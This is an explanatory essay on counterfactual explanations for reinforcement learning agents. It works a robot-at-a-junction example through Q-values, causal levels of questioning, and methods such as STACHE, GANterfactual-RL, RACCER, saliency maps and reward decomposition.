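# Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning agents, and what their internal networks can and cannot explain

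## What an agent's networks store and what people ask of them

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives rewards or penalties, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have built such agents for games, robots, driving and the design of medical treatments. Most rely on neural networks, and nobody can tell from the numbers inside a large network why the agent turned left rather than right. A counterfactual explanation tries to answer that question by comparing what the agent did with something else it could have done, or the situation it was in with one where it would have acted differently.

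Researchers disagree about where to get the information needed to answer "why not the other way?" when someone asks it about an agent's choice. Some take it from the trained agent's own networks. Others argue that training discards the necessary information, so someone must keep records while the agent learns, or supply a model of its environment or a causal model. Much of the disagreement depends on what the networks store and on what the person means, since the question can be understood in at least three ways.

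### States, actions and rewards

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual formal picture. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number that can be negative. The rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions, is the policy. The transition model, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Together with the rewards, these make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on how the agent got there. (Real robots rarely see the whole state. A camera shows what is in front of it, and two different places can look alike. The simpler picture will do here.)

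The agent's aim is to maximise the return, a sum over all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose weight with delay. At 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's weight. Murphy also interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. Under that interpretation, 0.5 means a 50% chance of ending at each step, which is very high. Values such as 0.95 or 0.99 are more common, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic short.

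The quantity that matters most for explanation is the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. "Expect" has its statistical sense here: an average over everything chance might do. The value of a state, V(s), is the same kind of average without a choice of first action, and for an agent that always acts as well as possible it equals the largest Q-value in that state. For such an agent the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

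Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The equation lets one compute long-run values from single steps by working backwards from the end.

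### A robot at a junction

A simplified scene from *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this. A user expects an agent to take the shorter-looking upper route around a wall, but the agent takes the lower one.

A robot stands at a junction. If it goes up, it has a 25% chance of falling down a flight of stairs, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Otherwise it enters a one-way corridor, and its next move reaches the goal, for a reward of +1. If it goes down, it can reach the goal safely in three moves, and after the first it can still step back to the junction. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.5.

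Start with the upper route. In the corridor only one move is possible and it pays 1, so the corridor has a value of 1. Seen from the junction, that value lies one step away and counts for half:

Q(up) = 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 + 0.375 = 0.125

On the lower route the last move pays 1, so the state before it has a value of 1 and the state before that a value of 0.5. One more step back:

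Q(down) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

At the junction, a well-trained robot goes down. After that first move it never steps back to the junction, because stepping back is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and carrying on is worth 0.5.

The risk of falling on the stairs determines this choice, not the heavy discount. For any discount γ, going up is worth −0.25 + 0.75γ and going down is worth γ², which is higher for every γ from 0 to 1. If the discount stayed the same but the risk of falling were p instead of 25%, going up would be worth 0.5 − 1.5p, which exceeds the 0.25 for going down when p is below one in six.

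### What each kind of agent keeps

That calculation used the transition model: someone had to know about the 25%. Most agents learn their values without it. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects one of them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Suppose the corridor's value has already settled at 1. Each time the robot goes up, the update pulls Q(up) towards −1 if it falls and towards 0.5 if it gets through. With one fall in every four attempts, these pulls balance at 0.125, the same number as before, although the agent has never estimated the probability of falling. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the value network replaces the table of Q-values, so that the agent can also estimate Q-values for states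 it has never met.

An agent of this kind takes whichever action has the largest Q-value. It has no separate policy, because the value function defines one implicitly (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Policy optimisation methods represent the policy explicitly, in a policy network, and adjust that network's parameters directly to raise the expected return. REINFORCE, a basic method of this family, learns only a policy, and its estimates of which way to adjust the parameters are noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a value network (the critic) alongside the policy network (the actor). The critic supplies a baseline for judging how well an action turned out.

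Critics differ in what they estimate, and this affects what they can explain. In Murphy's overview of popular methods, the critic in soft actor-critic estimates a Q-value for each action, while the critic in A2C (advantage actor-critic) estimates only V(s), one number for the whole state. The critic of an A2C robot that has learned to go down at a junction therefore gives a value for being at the junction, but none for taking the other route.

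All of these agents are model-free. A model-based agent first learns the transition model and the rewards, then chooses its actions either by solving the Bellman equation on the learned model or by searching ahead through possible futures. Researchers call a learned transition model a world model when the agent can run it forward to simulate what would follow an action. Model-based methods are attractive mostly because model-free methods can need a very large number of interactions with the environment, and on a real robot each interaction takes time and may lead to repairs. The model matters for explanation because of what it contains.

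| Agent | What it learns | What it holds about the junction after training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-values | Up 0.125, down 0.25 |
| REINFORCE | A policy | A high probability of going down, a low one of going up |
| A2C | A policy and state values | The same probabilities, and about 0.25 for the junction as a whole |
| Model-based | Transition model and rewards | After "up": stairs 25%, corridor 75%, and −1 for the stairs |

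Only the model-based agent has an entry for the stairs. Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that each Q-value sums up future experience in a single number, which is all the agent needs to act. The value 0.125 could also come from a completely safe route that reaches the goal in four moves (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Researchers disagree about whether one could still recover the stairs from all the agent's values taken together.

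### Why people ask "why not?"

People seldom want to know every cause of an event. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found broad agreement that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened generally means "why P rather than Q?", even if they don't mention Q. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. For example, "because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a poor explanation of why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

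Miller also reports that people tend to ask why when something surprises them, and then the foil is what they had expected. A bystander who can see the short upper route, for example, wants to know why the robot didn't take it, rather than a full account of the robot's behaviour. This makes explaining easier in one respect, since an answer has to cover only the difference between the two routes.

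Machine learning took its standard form of counterfactual explanation from work on classifiers, programs that assign each input a label or a score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, were thinking about people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000, whom the lender turns down and tells that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns something to act on or to contest, and nobody has to describe the inside of the program. (Even a toy network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights.) To find such a statement, they hold the trained model f fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimises

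λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The desired output is y′, and d measures the distance between the altered input and the real one. Gradually raising λ forces the output towards y′, while the distance term keeps the change to the input small.

The choice of that distance strongly affects the results. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance on the law students' data, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data set codes as 0 or 1. They had to restrict race to those two values and rescale the other variables by their spread before the results made sense.

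They also specified that such a statement describes the model's "beliefs", which need not match reality, so one can produce it without knowing any causal relationship in the world. If the lender's program approves the application once someone changes the income field to £45,000, the explanation is true, even if a pay rise would not make the applicant a safer borrower.

### Three questions in one

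Miller warns against confusing the foil with the counterfactual. The foil is an alternative outcome, while the counterfactual, as theorists of causation use the word, is an alternative cause. The two are easy to tell apart in the loan example, where approval is the foil and the higher income is the counterfactual. But an agent's action is both an outcome of its policy and a cause of what happens next, so a person who asks the robot "why not up?" may be treating "up" as either.

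If we treat the robot's action as an outcome, we can ask in what state the robot would have gone up. The answer is a counterfactual state, which is similar to the real one but leads to a different action. It might be the same junction with a gate across the stairs, provided that the robot can see the gate and has learned what gates do. This applies the loan explanation to agents. Checking a proposed answer requires only the policy, because we can input the altered state and see which action the policy outputs.

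The forward question is what to expect if the robot goes up now, with "up" treated as a cause. The robot falls one time in four and otherwise reaches the goal on the next move, for an average return of 0.125. Alabdulkarim and colleagues want their agent to explain that the upper route passes close to the stairs, which answers a question of this kind.

One can also ask an individual counterfactual question, which is about a particular occasion. For example, if the robot went down at noon on Tuesday, what would have happened if it had gone up that time? It would either have fallen, for a return of −1, or have got through, for a return of 0.5, so the answer cannot be 0.125. Which outcome would have occurred depends on some detail of that moment, such as whether a wheel would have slipped.

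In Murphy's notation, the next state is a fixed function of the state, the action and a noise term, s′ = M(s, a, ε), where ε stands for everything that chance contributes. Researchers on causality call this a structural equation, and a set of such equations a structural causal model. Averaging over ε gives the transition model, which is enough to answer the forward question. To answer the individual counterfactual, one must keep the value of ε that actually occurred and change only the action.

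An action can turn out better on one occasion and still be the worse decision. Suppose a badly trained robot at a junction goes up and gets through, for a return of 0.5. Going down would have brought 0.25, so going up was better on that occasion. But the robot was lucky, because the expected return was 0.125 for going up and 0.25 for going down. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives separating bad decisions from bad luck as a main reason to want individual counterfactuals, and illustrates them with a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. Before the boat moves, the best available prediction is an average over possible currents. Afterwards, its final position shows how hard the current pushed, and one can ask where the same current would have carried it on another heading. At the robot's junction, a safe trip along the lower route gives no information about whether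 a wheel would have slipped on the upper one, unless both routes share some cause, such as a wet floor.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a well-known classification into which these questions fit. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Association, P(y | x), concerns what seeing one thing implies about another: what does a symptom say about a disease?
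- Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns the effect of an action: will aspirin cure my headache?
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns what would have followed from x when in fact x′ happened and y′ came of it: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

The forward question is at Pearl's level of intervention, and the individual counterfactual is at his higher, counterfactual level. Information from one level cannot, in general, answer questions from a higher one. Pearl gives the example of a drug trial, which can establish a treatment's average effect. Researchers cannot go back and withhold the drug from the people who took it to see what would have happened to them.

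An agent trained by trial and error is better placed to learn the effects of its actions than a program that only observes. Pearl allows that planning systems gain knowledge of interventions by trying out their actions. The table of levels in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts supervised learning under association and multi-armed bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems with a single unchanging state, under intervention. A robot that has taken the upper route a thousand times has run a thousand experiments on it. But it has never taken both routes at once, and *Counterfactual World Models* contains a proof that records of single outcomes do not by themselves determine the individual counterfactual.

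Work on explainable AI uses the word "counterfactual" for all three questions. In Gajcin and Dusparic's survey (2022), *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, it mostly means an altered state or other circumstance that would change the agent's decision. Alabdulkarim and colleagues use it for the path the agent would follow after the user's preferred action, which is the forward question. *Counterfactual World Models* reserves the word for the individual case. Gajcin and Dusparic also place counterfactual explanations on Pearl's top level, which is in tension with Wachter and colleagues' claim that theirs need no causal knowledge of the world. The placement matters little for a policy network that always gives the same output for the same input. There is no noise to hold fixed, so "what would it do with this input?" and "what would it have done?" have the same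 answer. This reasoning does not extend to the question about the stairs, and a method that answers the question about the network may not help with it.

### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

A policy network superficially resembles a classifier with actions for labels, and Gajcin and Dusparic accept that some explanation methods carry over with little change. One difference they list is that a classifier treats its inputs as independent of one another, whereas an agent's present state depends on its earlier actions. In their example, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. It moves right because it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock lies further on. An explanation based only on the features of the present square would miss both the earlier action and the future goal.

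An agent's decisions can also depend on things that are not ordinary features of the state, such as which of several goals it is pursuing or how it weighs speed against safety. A car may therefore fail to brake even though it detected the obstacle. It is also less clear what needs explaining than it is with a loan decision. A passenger is unlikely to care why the steering angle changed by a degree, but may care very much why the car took the longer road, which depends on a whole plan rather than one action.

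Because of chance, going up at the junction can lead to different outcomes, whereas the loan program always gives the same answer to the same application. Anyone who explains the agent's choice by its consequence therefore has to specify whether they mean the average outcome, the worst case or what would have happened on that occasion.

Methods for classifiers often use the training data to judge which altered inputs are plausible, but an agent that learns by acting has no such fixed data set. One can collect states by letting the trained agent run, but as Gajcin points out in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview about the survey, states that would call for a different goal are unlikely to turn up in such a collection. A state that resembles the current one may also be unreachable from it. The interview shows a chess position that closely resembles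 the one in play and in which the move in question would be best, but the rules don't allow the players to reach it from there.

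## Asking the policy what it would do in another state

A policy network returns an output for any observation, including ones the agent has never encountered. Running the network on the right observation therefore shows exactly what the robot would do if there were a gate across the stairs, without training records or a model of the environment.

Choosing the input is the hard part. Most alterations leave the action unchanged, and many of those that change it mean nothing to a person. Researchers who take this approach focus on finding counterfactual states that are close to the real one and that people can understand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only five methods that explain an action through a counterfactual state.

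### Exact answers in a small world

The purest version comes from Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*. They describe each state by a short list of variables and measure the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + the number of categorical variables that differ

The sum runs over the numerical variables, such as coordinates. Categorical variables, such as colours, have no order, so each one that differs adds 1 to the distance. Of the states in which the policy chooses a different action, the minimal counterfactual states are those closest to the real state.

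To find every such state, a program queries the policy on all states at distance 1 from the real state, then on their neighbours, and so on outwards. It continues past a state only if the policy still chooses the original action there. This rule cannot make it miss a minimal counterfactual because, by definition, the policy chooses the original action in every state closer than the nearest counterfactual. The states it passes through make up what Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region, the connected set of states around the real one in which the action stays the same.

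They tried this on Taxi, a standard test game with 500 states, in which a taxi on a small grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the taxi and the passenger are in the same square, and the fully trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. If the taxi or the passenger is somewhere else, the agent drives instead. An untrained agent in the same state drives north into a wall, and its region contains nine states with no obvious connection. In another state, the taxi has to go south to reach the passenger. A half-trained agent goes north, and any change to the state alters its action. The fully trained agent goes south, and its region contains 125 states.

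A small region can therefore indicate precision (three states for a correct pickup) or confusion (one state for a wrong turn), and telling which requires knowing the game. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret a two-state region in a different navigation task as a lack of confidence. Their method does not support this reading, because it records only which action the policy chose, not the margin over the other actions.

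They acknowledge that no series of moves could lead from the real state to some of these states. They accept this because they want to probe the decision rule itself, including in situations the agent rarely meets. A bigger problem is that the search time grows with the size of the region. Someone also has to supply variables that mean something to people, which is hard when the agent sees only a screen and the obvious variables are pixels.

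### Redrawing the screen

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) studies an Atari agent whose input is four frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers. Tiny changes to many of these numbers can change the agent's action without a person noticing any difference. When Olson and colleagues tried an existing method that alters individual pixels, the frames either stayed the same or filled with specks like snow. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups worked on ways around this problem.

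Olson and colleagues trained a set of networks to generate complete new frames. They first split the agent's policy network just before its last layer. The first part turns the frames into 256 numbers, z, and the second turns z into a probability for each action, so z must contain everything the agent uses to choose its action.

Next, Olson and colleagues trained an encoder, which compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and a generator, which redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. They wanted changes in the probabilities to change the drawing. But the generator could redraw the frame well enough from the 16 numbers alone, so it learned not to use the probabilities. To prevent this, they added a discriminator, a network trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and trained the encoder to make that prediction as uncertain as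 possible. This pushes everything relevant to the choice of action out of the 16 numbers, so the generator can get that information only from the probabilities.

Simply setting the probability of the desired action to 100% would give the generator an input unlike any in its training, and the drawing would look wrong. So Olson and colleagues trained one more network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, which maps z into a smoother space where small movements still correspond to plausible internal states of the agent. Starting from the real state's point w₀ in that space, they look for the point w that minimises

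‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

Here π(w, a′) is the probability of the desired action a′ after the autoencoder decodes w. The first term keeps w close to the real state, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. The generator then produces a frame from the new probabilities and the original 16 numbers. In an example from Space Invaders, one enemy disappears and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

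The last step is the weak point because the search makes a′ likely at the point w, but training doesn't check whether the agent would choose a′ when shown the finished drawing. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *GANterfactual-RL* and found that the drawings did not reliably change the agent's action. They also wanted a method that needs no access to the agent's internals.

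Their solution was to sort states by the action the agent chooses in them, so that all the "left" states form one domain and all the "right" states another. Changing a "left" state into a "right" state then resembles turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background alone, and software for that already existed. Huber and colleagues adapted StarGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that translates images between many domains. In a GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Given a state s and a desired action a′, the generator G learns to minimise

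L = L_adv + λ₁ × L_cls + λ₂ × L_rec

L_adv is high when the discriminator can tell the new frame from a real one, and L_cls is high when the discriminator does not assign the frame to the domain of a′. L_rec measures the difference between the original frame and the new frame after the generator translates it back to the original action a: ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖. This discourages changes unrelated to the action.

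To collect training data, Huber and colleagues let the trained agent play, with one move in five made at random so that it would reach more varied situations. They discarded the states with random moves, removed duplicates and cut some examples of the most common actions. In their Pacman example, the agent doesn't take the fastest path to a pill in the corner. The generator redraws the scene without a nearby ghost, and there the agent takes the fast path.

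This training targets the desired action more directly than Olson and colleagues' does, but it still relies on the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself. Both generators can also produce impossible scenes. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) shows a screen from Pong with two paddles for one player, and a motorway scene with cars beside the road.

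Samadi and colleagues avoid pixels by using the list of objects that many simulators provide along with the image. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an agent, the teacher, on images in the usual way.
2. Train a small student network to imitate the teacher's choices from the object list alone. In the motorway task this list is 24 numbers, such as the positions and speeds of cars. Researchers call this step policy distillation.
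3. Run Wachter and colleagues' search on the student, to find the smallest change to the list that produces the desired action.
4. Turn the altered list back into images, show them to the teacher, and keep the result only if the teacher also switches to the desired action.

In one motorway scene, the search moves the car in front closer, and the agent changes lane to the left instead of speeding up.

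The final check uses the real agent, so any state that passes it is a true counterfactual for the teacher. But the smallest change that flips the student's action may not be the smallest that flips the teacher's. How closely the student and teacher agree depends on details of the training. In Pong, the students of one agent scored from 29% to 109% of their teacher's points, depending on the loss function. The framework ensures that cars look like cars, but it does not guarantee plausible states, although Samadi and colleagues say it does. The search formula contains only the desired action and the distance, so nothing in it keeps a car on the road.

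### States the agent could reach

All of these methods look for a state that resembles the real one. Gajcin and Dusparic had already objected in their survey that the agent may be unable to reach a similar state, and *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) bases a method on this objection. One of its test games is a frozen lake, where the agent's moves on ice may fail. Getting from one state to another that differs by a single square can take many attempts, and a single action may lead to a state that looks quite different.

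A developer can learn something from a state the agent cannot reach, although the network's output there may be arbitrary, since training did nothing to make it sensible. Such a state doesn't help someone who wants to change the decision. Gajcin and Dusparic compare telling a loan applicant "had your income been higher, you would have been approved" with "if you increase your income, you will be approved". The second is advice, and it can fail if the bank changes its conditions in the meantime.

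RACCER therefore searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the real state x to a counterfactual state x′, and scores the sequence on three measures. The formulas below follow Gajcin's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, which clears up some inconsistent signs in the 2023 paper.

- Reachability, or temporal distance, is the number of actions in the sequence: TD(A) = |A|. The program rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.
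- Fidelity, F(A), is the average probability P(aⱼ | xⱼ) that the agent's own policy would take each action aⱼ in the state xⱼ where the sequence calls for it. (The 2023 paper multiplies the probabilities instead.)
- Stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent chooses the desired action once the sequence is over: C(A) = P[π(x′) = a′]. The program estimates it by running the sequence several times and counting.

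The best sequence minimises

L(A) = w₁ × TD(A) + w₂ × (1 − F(A)) + w₃ × (1 − C(A))

subject to the condition that the agent does choose a′ in x′. Gajcin set all three weights to 1.

A counterfactual can be true and still lack fidelity to how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent must collect either a red or a blue key before it opens a door. It may be true that the agent would now be heading for the door if it had picked up the red key, but if its policy always prefers the blue key, that statement is misleading.

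When an agent has only Q-values, the measure has a flaw: fidelity partly reflects the scale of the rewards. Such an agent has no probabilities to average, so RACCER creates them with the softmax formula, P(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, b), where the sum runs over all available actions b. For the robot at the junction, with Q-values of 0.125 for going up and 0.25 for going down, this gives a 47% probability of going up, which the robot never does. Multiplying every reward by ten would lower that probability to 22% without changing the robot's behavior.

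Fidelity also conflicts with the purpose of the search, because reaching a state where the agent decides differently often takes actions it would not normally choose. In Gajcin's tests on four simple environments, no version of RACCER averaged a fidelity score above 0.32 out of 1.

The original version builds a tree with the real state at its root. In each round, the program picks a state in the tree using a standard rule that balances branches that have scored well against branches it has seldom tried. It tries every action from that state, scores the resulting states with L, and passes the scores back towards the root. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the best remaining state.

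In a small grid game where the agent has to shoot a dragon, RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 questions, while the GAN method produced a state for all of them. But in 80 of the 123 cases, returning nothing was correct because a well-trained agent would never take the action in question. For example, the agent never needs to move left when the dragon is in the rightmost column.

The tree search is slow and covers only the future. On a driving task and a farming task, Gajcin found that a single explanation could take up to an hour. Two later variants, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, replace the tree with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a population of action sequences, then repeatedly mutates and recombines them and keeps the best. It keeps each sequence that no other sequence beats on all three measures, rather than adding the measures together, so a user can receive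 several explanations and nobody has to choose weights.

RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and looks for what could happen next to make the agent decide differently. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for what could have happened differently before. It counts only the actions from the point where the alternative history first departs from the real one. This comes close to an individual counterfactual, but the program draws new chance events on each run instead of repeating the ones that actually occurred, so it can find a past that might have led to another decision but not what would have happened on that occasion.

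Gajcin also checked whether the agent could reach the states that the GAN method generated. In the frozen lake and the dragon game, a search found a sequence of actions leading to the generated state in fewer than 5% of cases. The search was not exhaustive, so some of the other states may be reachable, but in the dragon game only 32% of the generated states were legal under the rules.

### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

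Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four methods on a more realistic task, a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing system. They built a software library, EARL, that contains all four: GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind. The agent observes 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations. At every step it chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten. It receives a large penalty for shortages and a small one for each bike it moves.

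Gajcin and colleagues took 306 states that came up while the agent ran and selected the 100 in which the choice of action mattered most. For each of these, they used each method to search for a state where the agent would have acted differently.

| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Coverage | Plausible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Around 16 hours | 0.00073 s | 99% | 82% | 69% |
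| RACCER (tree search) | None | 191.2 s | 99% | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 34.8 s | 99% | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 70.7 s | 99% | 100% | 59% |

Coverage is the share of questions for which a method found a counterfactual state. A state counted as plausible if it broke none of three rules, such as the rule that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. The RACCER methods score 100% on plausibility by design, because every state they return comes from the simulator.

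The GAN method takes a long time to train, but after roughly 1,500 explanations its total time, including training, falls below that of RACCER-Advance. An operator who wants an answer while the system is running may care less about the total than about whether each explanation takes a millisecond or half a minute. The last column shows that the GAN method changed about 26 of the 38 features on average, and even the tree search changed about 12. With that many changes, it is hard to see what made the difference.

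The near-perfect coverage also depends on Gajcin and colleagues accepting any change of action. This agent has 250 actions, so moving six bikes instead of seven would count. Miller found that people usually have a particular alternative in mind. In an earlier study of the same system, Gajcin had asked about a specific other action, picked from the four the agent used most. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind still found a state every time, but always at the maximum distance of five actions and with a stochastic certainty of 0.00, meaning that following the same sequence again would almost never lead the agent to choose that action. Only 39% of the GAN method's states were realistic.

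The methods also have different requirements. To compare action sequences fairly, a RACCER program has to start each one from the same state, so it needs an environment that it can reset to that state. The simulation in the bike-sharing test could not originally restart from an arbitrary point, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function for it. RACCER-Advance then worked through 24 generations of 100 sequences for each explanation. The GAN method does not run the environment while it explains. It needs only recorded states labelled with the agent's actions (500,000 in this case), and after training it produces each explanation in a single pass.

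This limits where RACCER can work. Doctors cannot return a patient to an earlier state 2,400 times to try other treatments, so without a good simulator RACCER would need a substitute, such as a learned world model or a reverse world model that works backwards from a desired decision. RACCER uses the policy network to determine what the agent would do in each state, but it also needs the simulator to determine which states can follow which.

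### Where the decision flips

Even a perfect counterfactual state does not show what the agent expected to happen. Olson and colleagues say they do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy. RACCER simulates the future, but it stops at the point where the agent would choose the other action, so it does not show what that action would lead to.

Viewers tend to fill this gap themselves. Huber and colleagues take the Pacman scene without the ghost as a sign that the agent fears ghosts. The two images show that the ghost affects the agent's choice, but not that the agent expects to lose a life. An agent that waits near a ghost because the ghost will soon be worth points could produce the same pair of images, and Huber and colleagues trained one agent whose largest rewards came from eating ghosts.

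The robot at the junction has the same problem. Suppose it has learned about gates and goes up when a closed gate blocks the stairs. The gate is then a correct counterfactual, and it shows that the robot avoids going up because the stairs are open. Suppose a second robot falls half the time instead of a quarter of the time, but loses only 0.25 per fall instead of 1. Going up is also worth 0.5 × (−0.25) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 to this robot, so it too goes down when the stairs are open and up when the gate is closed. The two robots would give identical explanations, although the first avoids a rare, serious fall and the second a frequent, minor one.

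## Reading reasons from the value network

Researchers who build explanations on Q-values argue that an agent's reasons must lie in the numbers it compares when it chooses an action. On this view, explaining a choice means splitting those numbers into parts that people can understand.

The simplest explanation, which does not break the action values into parts, is that the robot at the junction went down because going down is worth 0.25 and going up is worth 0.125. This is correct and requires only the trained network. It also gives the margin between the two actions, which a counterfactual state does not, but the margin is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the rewards. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also object that a user cannot easily act on such a comparison. Someone who learns about the stairs can block them, but someone who learns only the two values cannot tell what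 to change.

### Which parts of the screen matter

Researchers can also test which parts of the input affect a trained network's output. They show the results in a saliency map, a copy of the agent's screen with the influential regions highlighted. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of a frame I to get an altered frame I′. They score the patch by how much the blur changes the estimated value, ½(V(I) − V(I′))², or the policy's outputs, and repeat this at every fifth pixel. Gradient methods instead differentiate the output with respect to each pixel. This is fast, but the change that most affects the output may be one that no real screen would contain. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. Researchers take the highlighted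 regions to be the information the agent uses. For example, when Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent lined up a winning shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the opponent's predictable movements.

Saliency maps of Q-values are ambiguous because each Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is in that state, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Something that raises the values of "up" and "down" equally will appear on the map without affecting the choice. Researchers can also misinterpret the maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) counts 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. To make such claims easier to check, Beylier, Selder and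 colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as a ball or paddle. They follow these totals through training and compare them with behaviour, for instance after changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout. Even a reliable map, like a counterfactual state, does not show what the agent expects to happen.

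### One value for each kind of reward

Finding out what the agent expects requires splitting the value itself. Designers often build a reward by adding up several kinds. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, had more than ten, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give it the separate rewards and train a separate set of Q-values for each kind of reward c, so that

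Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The robot at the junction has two kinds of reward, one for reaching the goal and one for falling.

| | Goal | Fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| Down | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Down minus up | −0.125 | +0.25 | +0.125 |

Going up is better for reaching the goal because the route is shorter, but the risk of falling outweighs that advantage. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. It also distinguishes this robot from the one with frequent, minor falls, for which the same 0.125 is the sum of 0.25 for the goal and −0.125 for falling.

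The parts add up to the right total only if they all assume the same future behaviour. Each training update therefore finds the action a⁺ with the largest total value in the next state, and corrects every component on the assumption that the agent will take a⁺:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + η × [r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when a table stores the values, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values, the network's estimates came very close to them.

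An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained each component as though the agent would pursue only that kind of reward. In the grid world, the resulting agent stood next to a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once. The treasure component's value for a step into the wall was based on the agent taking the treasure next, while the gold component's value was based on the agent fetching gold next, and the sum counted both.

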